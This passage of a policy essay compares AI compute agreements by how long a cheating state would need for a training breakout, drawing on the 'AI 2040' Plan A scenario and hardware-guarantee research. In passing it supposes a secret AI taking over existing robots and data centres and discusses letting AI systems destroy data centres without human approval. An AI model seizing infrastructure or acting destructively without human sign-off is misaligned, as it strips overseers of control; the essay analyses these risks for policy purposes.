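Suppose that two states each need the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that one starts 30 days before the other. Preparation and post-training take both states equally long, so they don't affect the lead. The table shows how removing chips changes the lead by comparing a world in which each state has a million H100-equivalents with one in which each has 10,000. In the last two rows, the state that starts first also has undeclared chips, and the other state uses only its declared chips.

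| | One million chips each | 10,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater's compute stage | 17 days | 4.5 years |
| Share of the cheater's run finished when the rival starts | All | 1.8% |
| Cheater's lead | 30 days | 30 days |
| Cheater's lead with 10,000 hidden chips | 30 days | 2.3 years |
| Cheater's lead with 100,000 hidden chips | 32 days | 4.2 years |

If there are no hidden chips, removing 99% of the chips makes the absolute breakout time 100 times as long but leaves the lead the same, because both states slow down equally. The objection therefore fails in this case.

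A cheater with fewer chips can also do less with its 30 days. In that time, a million chips could complete nearly two more training runs of the same size, or run a great many copies of the new model, while 10,000 chips could complete about 2% of one run. If the advantage of going first comes from further computing, the halt cuts that advantage a hundredfold. The halt doesn't reduce the advantage if the cheater can immediately use the model for something that takes few chips, such as a cyberattack on the rival's data centres.

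As explained earlier, hidden chips barely shorten a breakout under a training cap but can shorten it by years under a strict halt. The cheater's lead grows by as much as the breakout shortens.

If the responder's chip factories still worked, it could make new chips and finish about 14 months after it decided to respond, as a state does in the earlier example of a halt that removes 99% of the chips. A cheater with 100,000 hidden chips would finish in about five months, so its lead would be ten months instead of 4.2 years. The lead would be about 16 months if the agreement had idled the factories, and the full 4.2 years if it had dismantled them. The cheater's own breakout time would be five months in all three cases, because its hidden chips are already made. In this example, closing the factories therefore delays only the honest state, which is a good reason to take Schelling's advice about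 equal readiness seriously.

### Why Plan A keeps a large stock of chips

The AI Futures Project drew a similar conclusion about hidden chips. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, contains Plan A. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

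*What Is AI 2040?*, by the Japanese consultant Hamamoto (2026), gives the fullest account of the terms outside the scenario itself. In 2029, the first year of the agreement, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. By the end of that year, the agreement accounts for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power (about 2,800 H100-equivalents). Each side sends inspectors to the other's infrastructure. All new training stops, but companies can keep running existing models, and each side fits devices to the other's data centres to check that nobody is training.

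In the scenario, about 1% of past chip sales cannot be traced to a final location. Satellite images account for half of that 1%, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a slightly different figure, with inspectors locating 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides audit, and factory inspectors make sure that new chips go there too. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

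Research restarts in 2030, and nearly all of it is published. The world's stock of chips reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the parties pause again. They spend the next five years using these AIs to work out how to make more capable ones trustworthy.

One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so open research has about 200 times the covert project's computing power. The supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a state could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power out of the count, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median is 1.5 million, three times the branch's figure, but the estimate does not account for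 the chance that the other side later finds the project.

By the formula for the compute stage, 500,000 chips would finish the example run in 33 days. But Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and in the scenario's branch the covert project would finish in about 2044. These estimates are much longer because the danger point is much further away and the project has to do the research as well as the final training run. The group's rule of thumb is that ten times as much computing makes this research about five times as fast. With a two-hundredth of the computing, a covert project would therefore need about 40 years to do a year of open research. The decade or so in the scenario makes sense if the covert project also learns from published methods.

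If the estimate is right, the covert project never gets a lead. By 2034 it would have 1/120,000 of the world's chips, and the monitored companies would have much better AI. Under a strict halt, 500,000 hidden chips would be 50 times what a state was allowed to keep in the two-state example. Plan A keeps the cheater small relative to everyone else, but it makes everyone else's absolute breakout time very short.

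### What happens if the deal breaks down

In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calculates that, by the rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is hard to believe, because some steps in research take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. Even if the true figure were a few weeks, governments would have very little time to respond.

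A government that knows its rival could do this in weeks has a strong reason to go first. This is the rearmament race Schelling described, except that it is much shorter and the means of rebuilding are already in place.

The AI Futures Project recognised this problem and proposed mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country's forces could easily reach the other's data centres. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. If one side broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

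Forethought raises practical doubts about this. The victim might need days to detect the violation, and by then the cheater could have finished or copied its weights elsewhere. The cheater might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and sent troops to guard the sites.

Its main doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, knowing that the Americans would then destroy China's, or it could leave them alone and race. Destroying them would leave China further behind. In 2040 China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%, so China would have a little over half as much. After the destruction, both countries would still have some older chips in protected storage, in their proportions from before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%, so China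 would have only a tenth as much. The attack would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild.

Schell's threat doesn't have this weakness, because a state whose rival is rearming wants to rebuild anyway. China would carry out the threat in Plan A only if it feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than it feared losing its economy and falling behind. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

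Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's writers put the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. At those odds, the position a collapse would leave the world in matters nearly as much as how well the agreement works while it lasts.

Forethought leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at first. The agreement would ban new data centres and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better methods. Governments could allow more chips later if they needed them, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. The drawback is that methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is not sure which arrangement is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

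### If the danger is the AI itself

The argument about leads assumes that a second state with the same AI makes the world safer, or at least restores a balance. That is plausible if the danger is that one country will use AI to dominate the others. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, a responder that catches up only adds a second uncontrollable AI. In that case, only the first state's finishing time matters in the two-state example, and it is 17 days if each state has a million chips and 4.5 years if each has 10,000.

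Nate Soares of MIRI holds roughly this view of the danger. In remarks collected by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that people working with AIs during the pause would find a safe way to build superintelligence, and thinks they would probably settle on wrong answers and go ahead. He prefers a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, and hopes that Plan A might at least produce evidence that would persuade leaders to switch. MIRI's draft agreement is milder than a full shutdown, since most chips would keep running.

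Plan A rejects a shutdown mainly on the grounds that it would not last. Alexander calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and points to the Iran deal and the lapsed nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia. This is a fair reading of the record, but it can also support a halt, because if agreements tend to collapse, it is better for them to collapse when nobody has the chips for a quick breakout.

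A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argued for an agreement under which both sides would destroy many of their chips, the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes them, and would break up the teams that know how to use them. The reader thought that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement.

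A member of the project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would have little strategic value in Plan A, would matter far more after a shutdown. It might spend the 2030s making its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient while governments argued about how to restart. By 2040 it could be a few years away from automating AI research, with no competitor.

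The reader gave several answers:

- Governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would not want a covert project.
- Spies would probably find one (the reader put this at more than 70%), and the other side would then bomb it.
- Chips mostly fail after about five years, and the project could not replace them.
- A secret AI would have few robots and data centres to work with, so any attempt to build them would be visible. Under Plan A it could try to take over the ones that already existed.

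These points are not equally strong. Fear of AI does not remove the temptation to cheat because, as another commenter noted, a government that thinks AI is very dangerous will agree to a lower limit and can still gain by going slightly above it. As for chip lifetimes, the formula gives about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP for 100,000 chips over five years, eleven times the example run. If methods had become ten times as efficient, that would be equivalent to 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods available at the start of the agreement. Chip wear alone would therefore stop the project only if the danger point were very high.

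The last answer matters most for comparing the two kinds of agreement. A secret project in a world without large data centres might build a dangerous AI and still be unable to do much with it for some time. Nobody knows how long, because nobody knows how much a superintelligence could do with few chips and no factories.

### What the first defector gains

An agreement is stable if no government expects to do better by breaking it first, so one can compare agreements by what the first defector would gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse the stability of agreements built on special hardware in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would have a secure processor that can prove what the chip has done or stop it from doing certain things.

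Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements based on verification from agreements based on rulesets. In the first kind, the hardware helps states check each other, and the states have to respond to violations themselves. In the second kind, the chips block forbidden work, so a state would have to defeat the hardware before it could cheat. They conclude that both states could have good reasons to comply under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that the analysis is simplified, with only two possible actions and two possible outcomes. Such a model can't easily represent the difference between a lead of 30 days and a lead of two years, which is the difference that matters here.

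The first defector's gain depends on whether it openly uses declared chips or secretly uses hidden ones:

| Agreement | Open breakout with declared chips | Secret project with hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap, a million chips each | Large: the run can finish before the rival starts | Small: hidden chips add hours or days to the lead |
| Halt, 10,000 chips each | Small: the rival stays 30 days behind and can start when the run is 2% done | Large: a lead of months or years |
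| Plan A | Very large unless the other side destroys the data centres | Small: the project starts with an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's chips, and its share shrinks |
| Rules built into the chips | Small if the hardware holds | Depends on how many chips lack the hardware |

The hardware would need to prevent both forbidden training and model theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state would have to tamper with many chips to train a forbidden model, but might need to compromise only one device to steal a finished model. Stealing one would shorten the thief's breakout time without any training.

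An open withdrawal gives a state much less of a head start than a secret one, because its rivals can use the notice period to prepare and begin on the same day. The lead then depends only on how quickly each side can build up its chips, so a halt that leaves the parties equally ready would give nobody an advantage. The United States and China would find equal readiness hard to negotiate because they have very different numbers of chips and factories. Plan A deals with this by letting China nearly catch up, and Forethought objects to the plan partly because of that.

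The lead under a halt shrinks if a dangerous model takes less computing than the example run. If it takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and each side has 10,000 declared chips while the cheater has another 100,000 hidden, the lead falls from 4.2 years to about six months. The cheater's absolute breakout time also falls, from five months to 15 days. Someone worried about uncontrolled AI would find this worse, while someone worried about the balance of power might find it better.

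How quickly a lead becomes decisive also matters. If a government could disarm its rivals within 30 days of getting the AI, the 30-day lead in the two-state example would be decisive with either number of chips. States would then have to stop the cheater before it finished, which requires a long absolute breakout time. If a lead becomes decisive only after a year or two, the 30 days hardly matter and the danger comes from hidden chips, as the AI Futures Project fears. A large monitored stock, or at least working factories, would then be more useful.

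People who fear AI itself cannot entirely ignore the lead, because governments decide whether to stay in an agreement, and many governments fear a rival more than they fear AI. A government that suspects its rival of hiding 100,000 chips under a strict halt might restart before the evidence is clear, and if the suspicion were wrong, it would have started the race itself.
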